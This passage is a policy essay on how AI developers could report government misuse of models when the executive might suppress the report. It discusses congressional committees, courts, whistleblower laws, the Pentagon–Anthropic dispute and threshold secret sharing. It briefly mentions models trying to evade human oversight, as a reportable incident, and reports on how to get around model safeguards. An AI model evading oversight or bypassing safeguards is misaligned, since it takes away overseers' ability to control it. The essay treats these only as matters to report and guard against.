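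A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking. The engineer couldn't safely rely on it, because US courts don't let people charged under the Espionage Act argue that the public needed to know.

Gag orders on data demands stop companies from disclosing the government's demands for other people's data, so they wouldn't apply to the office's own use of the model. For example, if investigators wanted to read a journalist's conversations with a chatbot, they could ask a judge for a warrant and for an order that stopped the developer from telling her. The FBI can also demand some customer records by letter, without a judge, and forbid the company to reveal that it received the letter. Companies can challenge these bans in court.

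Invention secrecy orders are narrower still. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes publishing it would harm national security. Officials can renew the order every year. An order could stop a developer from describing a new training method, but only if the developer had applied for a patent, and companies that want to keep a method secret often don't apply for one.

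Export controls can stop a company from sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States. In the 1990s, officials told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish encryption code. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that the code was speech protected by the Constitution. Export controls would be a poor way to suppress a report that an office is ranking politicians, because the report contains no controlled technology. They can still hurt the company that published it.

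The executive can also try to learn in advance what a company may disclose. In late 2026, President Trump directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

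After the talks broke down, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. In announcements on February 27 and March 3, 2026, they told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, opens with this summary of events.

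The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier whose model might refuse a lawful task during an operation, when lives could be at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon said that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. Anthropic argued that the government was illegally punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and that the law was meant for hostile foreign actors.

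Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose a risk under it | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
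| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Request for a rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had already sided with Anthropic in March. Her August order describes the government's record as "slim". She found that the supply chain risk designation was invalid under the procurement law and was unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

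The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government from the start, and in April it declined to block the designation while the case continued. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military buys AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

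In September the majority upheld the designation. It had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had also skipped procedures the law requires before a designation, but the judges called this harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires malicious intent.

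Seventeen former national security officials urged the full appeals court to reconsider. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and took this as a sign that the reasons came afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

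Lin's ruling is the best evidence so far that the executive will retaliate against an AI company for what it says in public. The appeals court disagreed about the motive, though it was ruling on a different law. In both cases, Anthropic had refused a contract term and argued about it openly, but had not exposed government misconduct. Officials might react more harshly to a developer that published the engineer's finding, but the dispute doesn't prove that they would.

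The appeals court's reasoning might also apply when a developer acts on what it finds. Suppose the office belonged to the Pentagon, and the developer retrained its model to refuse to rank political opponents. The Pentagon could call this a built-in restriction that makes the model unreliable, and under the September ruling the developer's good motive wouldn't help. The developer could reply that the ranking was illegal, and the judges might well treat refusing illegal work differently from refusing lawful work. But the developer would have to prove the illegality in court after losing the contracts.

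The punishment had limits. The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, but it doesn't bar the company from working with the rest of the government. Anthropic could also make its case in public because the contract terms weren't classified. A developer in a dispute over a classified project might have to make much of its argument in private.

### The export-control suspension

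The government's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter's ban on foreign nationals covered even those who worked for Anthropic, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government hadn't ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic cut off every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

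Late in June, the Commerce Department allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Access began to return on July 1, so most customers lost the models for about 19 days.

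The Commerce Department's restrictions are harder to call retaliation than the Pentagon's designation. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials about the safeguards, and the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to changes. The White House also asked OpenAI, which the Pentagon hadn't blacklisted, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. But Anthropic was already suing the government when the department acted, and it received an order rather than a request.

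The letter also didn't stop Anthropic from speaking publicly, and the company published its statement the same day. But the letter shows that the government can take a developer's best models off the market within hours, without first explaining why in public.

Once the method for getting around Fable's safeguards no longer worked, publishing it would let outside researchers test part of the government's explanation. They could try it on the models competitors were selling in June. If it worked just as well on those, the government would have to explain why only Anthropic got a letter.

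## Legislative committees and courts as recipients

A developer that is afraid to publish the engineer's finding could still show it to a congressional committee or a federal court, whose members the President can't dismiss. Voters choose members of Congress, and federal judges serve for life unless Congress removes them. Both can also keep a report confidential, so the developer would not have to publish unpatched vulnerabilities or training methods.

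Even an independent committee or court can act on a report about government abuse only if it gets the report without the executive's help, understands it, is allowed to tell others about it, and can compel people to hand over evidence or stop the abuse. Most of the US bodies that hear secrets today fail at least one of these tests.

### The eight-member rule

By law, the President must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed about the government's intelligence work, including covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad without revealing the United States' role. He normally has to report a covert action to both committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances", however, he may limit the report to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010 he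 has had to give written reasons for the restriction and send the other committee members a general description of the covert action. After 180 days he must either tell them the rest or justify the restriction again.

The rule wouldn't apply to the office in the invented case, because the same law forbids covert actions intended to influence American politics. But presidents have stretched the rule. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders about its warrantless wiretapping of calls between the United States and other countries. The law treats such intelligence collection separately from covert action, and a Congressional Research Service analyst concluded in 2006 that the limited notice appeared inconsistent with the law.

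Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the programme in July 2003. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't consult staff or lawyers, so he couldn't evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms so he could later prove what he had written. The public learned of the letter only after The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005.

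Law professor Heidi Kitrosser uses the term "information funnels" for arrangements that send secrets to a few members of Congress first. In a 2008 Cardozo Law Review article, she accepts that Congress may have good reasons to handle some secrets this way. But she objects that very narrow funnels leave those members unable to take advice, deliberate, or alert colleagues who could act, while the White House can truthfully say it informed Congress. Sending AI reports to a few members first would do less harm if any one of them could take a report to the full committee without the President's consent.

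### Whether Congress would understand a report

Any politician would understand the engineer's finding, but a report arguing that a model has no secret loyalties is much harder to assess. Congress would have to assess it without the Office of Technology Assessment, the science advisory body it closed in 1995.

Its staff also have limited experience with current AI. According to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), Senate staff may use three chat products, but the official in charge of the chamber's cybersecurity has not authorised agentic tools such as Codex and Claude Code, which complete tasks on their own. This caution is reasonable because the tools could send Senate data elsewhere. But a staffer who has never watched an agent work unattended would struggle to tell whether a developer's account of one was plausible.

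House members from both parties are trying to improve this, and launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those contacts would be useful after an accident, but less useful if an intelligence agency were suspected of misuse. A caucus is also an informal group with no subpoena power.

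### How Congress can release a secret

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from being prosecuted or sued for what they say in a debate or a hearing. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, and he placed the rest in its record. In 1972, the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel and his aide for these acts, but not for arranging for a private company to publish the papers as a book.

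The clause doesn't stop the Senate from punishing its own members. It can censure or expel a senator who reveals classified information, or take away a committee seat. To reveal a secret without breaking the Senate's rules, the Intelligence Committee has to follow section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which dates from 1976:

1. The committee votes that releasing the information would serve the public interest, and notifies the President.
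2. It may publish after five days unless the President objects personally and in writing, certifying that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
3. If he objects, a majority of the committee can refer the question to the full Senate.
4. The Senate debates it in closed session and may approve the release anyway.

Section 8 therefore lets the Senate publish a secret over the President's objection. This is one of the strongest powers in American government to pass on disclosed information, but the Senate is not publicly known to have ever used it.

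The House has a similar rule, which it first used in 2018. Republicans on its Intelligence Committee voted to release a memo accusing the FBI of misleading a court when it sought to monitor a former adviser to President Trump's campaign. Trump approved the release within days. The committee then voted unanimously to release the Democrats' rebuttal, but the White House objected, and a redacted version came out about three weeks after the original memo. When release depends on a majority vote, the President's allies can use the procedure to help him as easily as his opponents can use it to expose him.

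In some countries the executive controls the timing even more directly. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament must send its reports to the Prime Minister before it publishes them. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference. He did not clear it before the December election, and the committee published it in July 2020.

The executive also decides what counts as classified. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), Guariglia told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that excessive classification and overbroad protection of vendors' commercial information obstruct congressional oversight. Presidents have set most of the rules on classified information by executive order, and he asked Congress to write its own law.

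### Subpoenas and the President's party

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. Companies usually comply, and a developer that wants to disclose information but has signed a confidentiality agreement may ask for a subpoena to protect itself legally. Compelling the executive is harder. If an official refuses, Congress can refer the official for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. In the invented case, a committee would probably get the developer's logs long before it got the office's files.

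Normally, only a committee's majority can issue a subpoena. If the President's party controls the committee, its chair may not want to investigate him, and the minority can do little more than write letters. A 1928 law does allow any seven members of the House oversight committee, or five members of its Senate counterpart, to request information from an agency, but it is unclear whether the courts would enforce such a request. The Supreme Court agreed in 2023 to consider the question, but the Democrats who had sued dropped their case before the Court ruled.

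Party control can change quickly. In November 2026 the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Lau and colleagues list federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate. The President's party holds every committee chair until the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the office in the invented case had started work in spring 2026, a report sent only to committee chairs would have reached nobody from the parties whose politicians were on its list.

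A report should go to members of every major party at the same time. The members most likely to object to an abuse are those whose colleagues it targets, and they can object only if they know about it. An opposition party might leak a legitimate secret or make harmless work look sinister before an election, but members of the President's party would have the same document and could point out what the opposition had left out.

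### How a secret reaches a court

Developers can't send a report to a federal judge, because the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding actual cases. A plaintiff must show that the defendant has harmed her or is about to. A donor on the office's list could probably sue, but she would first have to find out that she was on it. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was intercepting their conversations with contacts abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue, because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their conversations or was about to.

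Public government actions are easier to challenge in court than secret ones. After export controls were imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, filed a federal lawsuit over them within the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any customer could see that the models were no longer available. When an action is secret, even a plaintiff who can show harm may lose, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out, and judges sometimes dismiss the case as a result.

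The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) suggests that this might cover AI companies that exaggerate what their products do. The complaint stays sealed while the Justice Department investigates. The act doesn't help an engineer who wants to report the government's own misuse of AI, because it treats the government as the victim and sends the evidence directly to the executive branch.

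Judges are used to handling secrets once they have a case. They can seal documents so that only the court and the parties see them, and hold proceedings in which only one party appears. Judges issue search warrants this way because a suspect who heard about the application might destroy the evidence. If the case goes to trial, the suspect can challenge the warrant there.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance for intelligence purposes, is different because the target usually never finds out. Until 2015, usually nobody argued against the government there. The judges did scrutinize applications. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators that about a quarter of the applications over three months in 2013 had changed substantially after the court reviewed them. But the judges had to rely mostly on the government's own account of the facts.

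Since 2015 the court has had to keep a list of at least five outside lawyers who can see classified material. When an application raises a new or significant legal question, the judge must appoint one of them or explain why that would be inappropriate. The lawyer can then argue for the privacy of people who don't know the case exists. In 2018, after hearing from appointed lawyers, the court ruled that some of the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were unlawful. But these lawyers have no client to tell them what the government left out, and they can't appeal if they lose.

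Congress could create a similar procedure for AI. For example, it could require an agency to get a court order before using a model to compile files on named Americans. The agency would explain its purpose, the developer would supply the logs, and an appointed lawyer would argue against the request. This would give the court a case to decide, and the judge could order the agency to stop. A dishonest agency would not apply, so the law would also have to let the developer tell the court about queries made without an order.

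### Telephone records under section 215

Congress and the surveillance court knew about the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that this covered the call records of millions of people under no suspicion, and it renewed its orders roughly every 90 days. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said.

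The intelligence committees received briefings on the programme. In 2009 and 2011 the Justice Department also prepared classified papers for other members to read before they voted on renewing the law. In 2011, however, the House committee did not share that year's paper with the rest of the House.

Two Democrats on the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, thought the government was misreading section 215 but were not allowed to explain how. Wyden told the Senate in May 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the law. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't correct it in public.

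Three months later, Edward Snowden's leak revealed the programme. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued within a week. As a customer of the telephone company named in the leaked order, it could show that the government had its records. In August the surveillance court issued its first full explanation of why it thought the programme legal, seven years after first approving it. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded, by a majority, that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court reached the same legal conclusion in ACLU v. Clapper. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and created the list of outside lawyers.

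Wyden and Udall understood the facts for at least two years before the leak. They say their private questions helped persuade the NSA to end a similar programme for email records in 2011, but they couldn't give the ACLU the one fact it needed to sue. Section 8 didn't help them because the committee's leaders from both parties supported the programme. The Speech or Debate Clause would have kept them out of prison if they had read out the court's order in the Senate, but they might well have lost their committee seats and any chance of learning about the next programme. If the engineer's finding went to a committee on the same terms, a couple of senators might be worried but unable to give the public a warning it could understand.

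### The 2019 whistleblower complaint

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer submitted a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, who was running to replace him. As the law required, the complaint went to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had 14 days to decide whether it was credible and urgent. Atkinson decided it was both and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire had seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

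Maguire didn't forward the complaint. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that it did not concern an intelligence activity under his authority, so the duty to forward it did not apply. Atkinson disagreed. On September 9 he told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The House committee subpoenaed it, newspapers began reporting on it, and Congress received it on September 25, about three weeks late. The House impeached the President that December, and the Senate acquitted him. The President dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

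Maguire may have acted in good faith. He called the situation unprecedented, and he had a legal opinion to support him. This makes the case more worrying for AI reports, because even an honest official with a duty to forward a report could withhold it on the advice of lawyers who work for the suspect. The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson could reveal its existence without Maguire's permission, and because the opposition controlled the House and could issue a subpoena.

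Some plans for AI have a similar weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines a single US government project to build AGI and includes "internal power grabs" among the crises the project should plan for. But under her plan, reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the project's board, selected officials in the executive branch, and audit and risk-monitoring teams. If the President were behind the power grab, the first people outside the project to receive a warning would be officials who work for him.

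She suggests modelling the emergency channel on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In the most detailed public account, from 1979, any official could write an alert and the system delivered it to all its recipients at once, but only the NSA could transmit it. Simultaneous delivery is a good idea, and adding congressional committees to the list would have prevented the delay in 2019, but the channel works only if no suspect can block the message.

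De Mooy proposes that if the government authority reviewing unreleased models fails to report on its work, an inspector general or Congress must be notified. Congress seems the safer choice, given what happened to Atkinson. The notice should also come from someone other than the official who owes the report, since an official who is withholding a report is unlikely to disclose that it is missing.

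### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give Congress a regular role in AI reporting. Developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about certain events, including a model trying to evade human oversight, the theft of model weights, and signs that a model can greatly speed up AI research. The Secretary would then have to inform ten members of Congress within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise.

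One provision would generally bar regulators and courts from using a report against the developer that submitted it, although they could still act on evidence they found elsewhere. This could make the reports franker, and it largely answers Hoefer's worry that companies will hold back whatever might help a prosecutor.

However, the bill has the same flaw as the 2019 procedure as a way of informing Congress about abuse by the executive. Congress would learn of reports only through the Secretary, whom the President can dismiss. The bill would require the Secretary to "inform" the members of each report but would not clearly require the Secretary to hand it over, so a one-line summary might satisfy the requirement.

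The choice of members is also lopsided. They are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees, but not their senior minority members. When one party controls both chambers, as the Republicans did when Moran introduced the bill, eight of the ten belong to that party. Even the eight-member rule for covert actions guarantees four members from each party.

The bill exempts the reports from public-records laws and has no rule on whether the ten members may share what they learn. The Secretary could share the reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, so the NSA could read a full report that the senior minority member of the House Intelligence Committee didn't know existed. Only the Secretary would gain a new power to subpoena developers.

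The bill's list of reportable events does not include misuse of a model by officials. The Secretary could add it by regulation, but a captured Secretary wouldn't. These problems would be fairly easy to fix by having developers send each report to the committees, their senior minority members, and the department at the same time, and by adding political misuse to the list.

Moran will probably have to reintroduce his bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it. In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed him as the only sponsor and the bill as before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may expand its incident reporting.

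### Whistleblower channels

If the developer won't report the office, the engineer can, though he may have a lot to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have given him little protection.

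SB 53 doesn't list legislators among the people to whom employees can report catastrophic dangers, though state officials may pass reports on to legislators. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also finds that the listed recipients may not be able to do much. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A company that retaliates against a whistleblower faces a state fine of at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue for damages.

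The company's internal channels are better designed. SB 53 requires a large developer to let covered employees report anonymously, give them monthly updates, and brief its board every quarter. These channels are useful when managers are ignoring a danger, but less useful when the developer is colluding with the government.

The engineer could also use California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reasonably believes he is reporting lawbreaking. According to LawAI, the law protects reports to government and law enforcement agencies and to any public body conducting an investigation or hearing. It would probably protect the engineer if he answered questions from a legislative committee that was already investigating. It's less clear that it would protect him if he went to a single opposition legislator before any inquiry began.

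The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who give information to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or any member or committee of Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote it with co-sponsors from both parties, partly because AI companies allegedly use non-disclosure agreements that deter employees from going to Congress, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office.

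The engineer's disclosure would also have to fall within the bill, which covers any violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, as well as a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. If the office were federal, its files might well violate the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their rights to speech and assembly. The office would surely claim the Act's exception for authorised law enforcement work, but the engineer would need only a reasonable belief that the office was breaking the law.

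The bill has three gaps that matter in the invented case. It restrains only employers, so it wouldn't stop the government from revoking the engineer's security clearance or prosecuting him. It covers only "lawful" disclosures, which could exclude classified material sent to Congress through the wrong channel. And a dismissed employee must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, another official the President can dismiss. He can take his case to a jury only if the Secretary hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, so a hostile Secretary could block the jury trial by quickly ruling against him, and he could then only ask an appeals court to review the decision.

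The bill also leaves out the press and the public. AIWI, which works on AI whistleblowing, recommends protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would help if the engineer told a committee and its chair did nothing. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500.

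| Channel | Who hears first | Would the President's opponents in Congress hear? | Does it cover the engineer's finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Secretary of Commerce | At least two party leaders, if the Secretary informs them | No |
| SB 53, reports of catastrophic danger | State Attorney General, a federal authority or the company | Only if officials pass the report on | No, the harm is too small |
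| California's general whistleblower law | A government agency, a public inquiry or the company | Yes, if one of their committees is investigating | Probably, if he reasonably believes it is illegal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Any listed recipient the employee chooses | Yes, directly | Probably, if he reasonably believes it is illegal |

### Who checks the overseers?

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts that states need some secrets and considers who could stop officials from using secrecy to hide wrongdoing. Judges tend to defer to the executive because they doubt their own ability to predict what harm a disclosure would do. Legislators may know more, but if they work in secret, citizens can't see what they do with a report, or tell whether they are challenging the executive, colluding with it or neglecting the job. Sagar thinks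 this is a basic flaw in relying on legislators and judges to police secrecy. Appointing another secret body to watch them wouldn't fix it, because citizens couldn't see that body's work either.

Sagar concludes that democracies depend in practice on unauthorised disclosures by officials. This troubles him because leakers answer to nobody and may have selfish or partisan motives. The telephone records programme supports his conclusion, since a court and two committees knew about it for years and it ended only after a leak.

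Voters can have some confidence in a committee that handles secrets, even though they can't see the secrets themselves. They can check who sits on the committee, whether its members come from rival parties, and whether every member gets the same documents. A member who would gain from exposing a cover-up is a reasonable substitute for public scrutiny, as long as she is allowed to speak.

Sagar could answer that rivals sometimes agree. The leaders of both parties supported the collection of telephone records, and the people it harmed had few defenders among those making the decision. The argument from party rivalry is therefore strongest when an abuse hurts one of the parties on the committee, as in the invented case, where the office is ranking opposition politicians. It is much weaker if the office is compiling files on an unpopular religious group that neither party wants to defend.

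A right for the minority to speak would help in both situations, because only a few members need to be willing to use it. For example, any two members of a committee could be allowed to publish a short statement describing in general terms what they believed the government was doing illegally, without names or technical details. Wyden and Udall could then have told the public in 2011 that the government was collecting the call records of people it did not suspect, and the ACLU might have had enough to sue two years earlier. A minority could misuse this right to raise a false alarm before an election, but the majority would have read the same report and could publish its answer the same day.

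## Sending the same report to several independent recipients

Each recipient discussed so far has a weakness that a suspect could exploit. The President can dismiss a regulator, a committee's majority can sit on a report, and a court can't read one until somebody brings a case. Publication avoids all these problems, but not every report is safe to publish. A developer could instead send the same report to several recipients at once, so the suspect would have to silence them all.

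Forethought recommends this as a fallback. From the standpoint of preventing a small group from seizing power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think it would be ideal to publish everything. They accept that this isn't always possible, because some information would endanger national security, help people misuse AI or expose a company's intellectual property. But they consider it essential that even this information goes to:

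- a significant number of the developer's employees
- officials in the executive branch
- legislators, including several from every major party
- expert bodies, such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors

Where possible, they would add academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists.

These recipients would do different jobs. Most legislators couldn't tell from a training log whether a model had a secret loyalty, so Forethought wants auditors to have deep enough access to confirm that a report is accurate and its redactions are appropriate. Legislators could then rely on the auditors' word. Employees may know things that nobody thought to put in the report, and legal protection for whistleblowers is meant as a backup if the other arrangements fail.

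Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. In the invented case, a model with a broader version of this instruction might have sent an alert before the engineer opened the logs. But models make mistakes, as the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police showed, so somebody should check an alert before acting on it. A colluding developer could delete an alert that only it received, so sending the alert to an auditor at the same time would be safer.

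A leader who wanted to seize power could try to abolish the whole arrangement, but Forethought argues that this would take the reports away from other powerful people, who could resist. A state attorney general who had received a report every quarter for two years would notice when they stopped, and would probably complain.

### How much extra recipients help

The numbers in this example are invented. Nobody has measured how often governments capture the recipients of AI reports, so only the comparisons matter.

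Suppose each recipient has a 30% chance of being captured, and one recipient's capture doesn't change the others' chances. A report sent to one recipient has a 70% chance of reaching an independent reader. A report sent to four fails only if all four are captured. The probability of that is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so the report has about a 99.2% chance of reaching at least one independent reader.

Adding recipients also raises the chance of a leak. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance that at least one of four leaks it is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. That risk seems acceptable for the engineer's finding, because a leak might hurt the people on the office's list but would also expose the office. Nearly quadrupling the risk is much harder to justify for a report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards.

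The suspect is also more likely to hear about the report. The chance that at least one captured body reads it rises from 30% with one recipient to 76% with four. That body can no longer suppress the report, but it can warn the office or start looking for the engineer. Developers should therefore leave out anything that would help identify the source.

The 99.2% figure assumes that recipients fail independently of each other, which is unlikely for federal bodies whose heads the same President can dismiss. Some of these bodies already share managers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the federal AI testing centre about six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross,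 the National Cyber Director. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House to report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which may well be true. But if a law named the centre, the science office and the cyber director as three recipients, the reports would in effect all go to these two men and their staff.

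Suppose there is a 20% chance that the President captures all four federal recipients together. If he doesn't, each still has a 12.5% chance of being captured independently of the others. Each recipient's overall risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%, so each would look as reliable as before if examined alone. But the chance that at least one remains independent falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.125⁴), or about 80%. Adding more federal bodies with the same shared risk could never raise it above 80%.

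If an outside body replaces one of the four, and it also has a 30% chance of being captured but independently of the rest, the report fails only if that body and the three federal bodies are all captured. The chance that the report reaches an independent reader rises to 94%. The outside body helps because the event that would capture the others doesn't capture it, even though it is no more trustworthy than the body it replaced.

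### Threshold release

Threshold release reduces the extra risk of leaks. If two of four recipients must agree before a sealed report opens, one careless recipient can't leak it. In the example with four independent recipients, the chance of a leak from the sealed report falls to 0.23%, below the 2% risk with a single ordinary recipient. However, at least two recipients must now be uncaptured instead of one, and the chance of that is 91.6%.

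This works less well when recipients tend to fall together.

| Four recipients (invented numbers) | Chance that one uncaptured recipient exists | Chance that two exist |
|---|---|---|
| All independent of each other | 99.2% | 91.6% |
| Four federal bodies | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Three federal bodies and one outsider | 94.0% | 78.9% |
| Two federal bodies and two outsiders | 98.1% | 87.6% |

If it takes two recipients to open a report, replacing only one federal body with an outsider doesn't help, because a President who captures the remaining federal bodies leaves the outsider with nobody to open it with. A legislature that wanted this protection would need at least two outside recipients.

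The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret in this way in 1979. A developer could use it as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the report with a secret number, called a key. Real keys are enormous, but suppose this one is 7.
2. It picks another number at random, say 3, and draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with every step. After one, two, three and four steps, the line's heights are 10, 13, 16 and 19.
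3. It gives each of the four recipients the encrypted report and one of these points.
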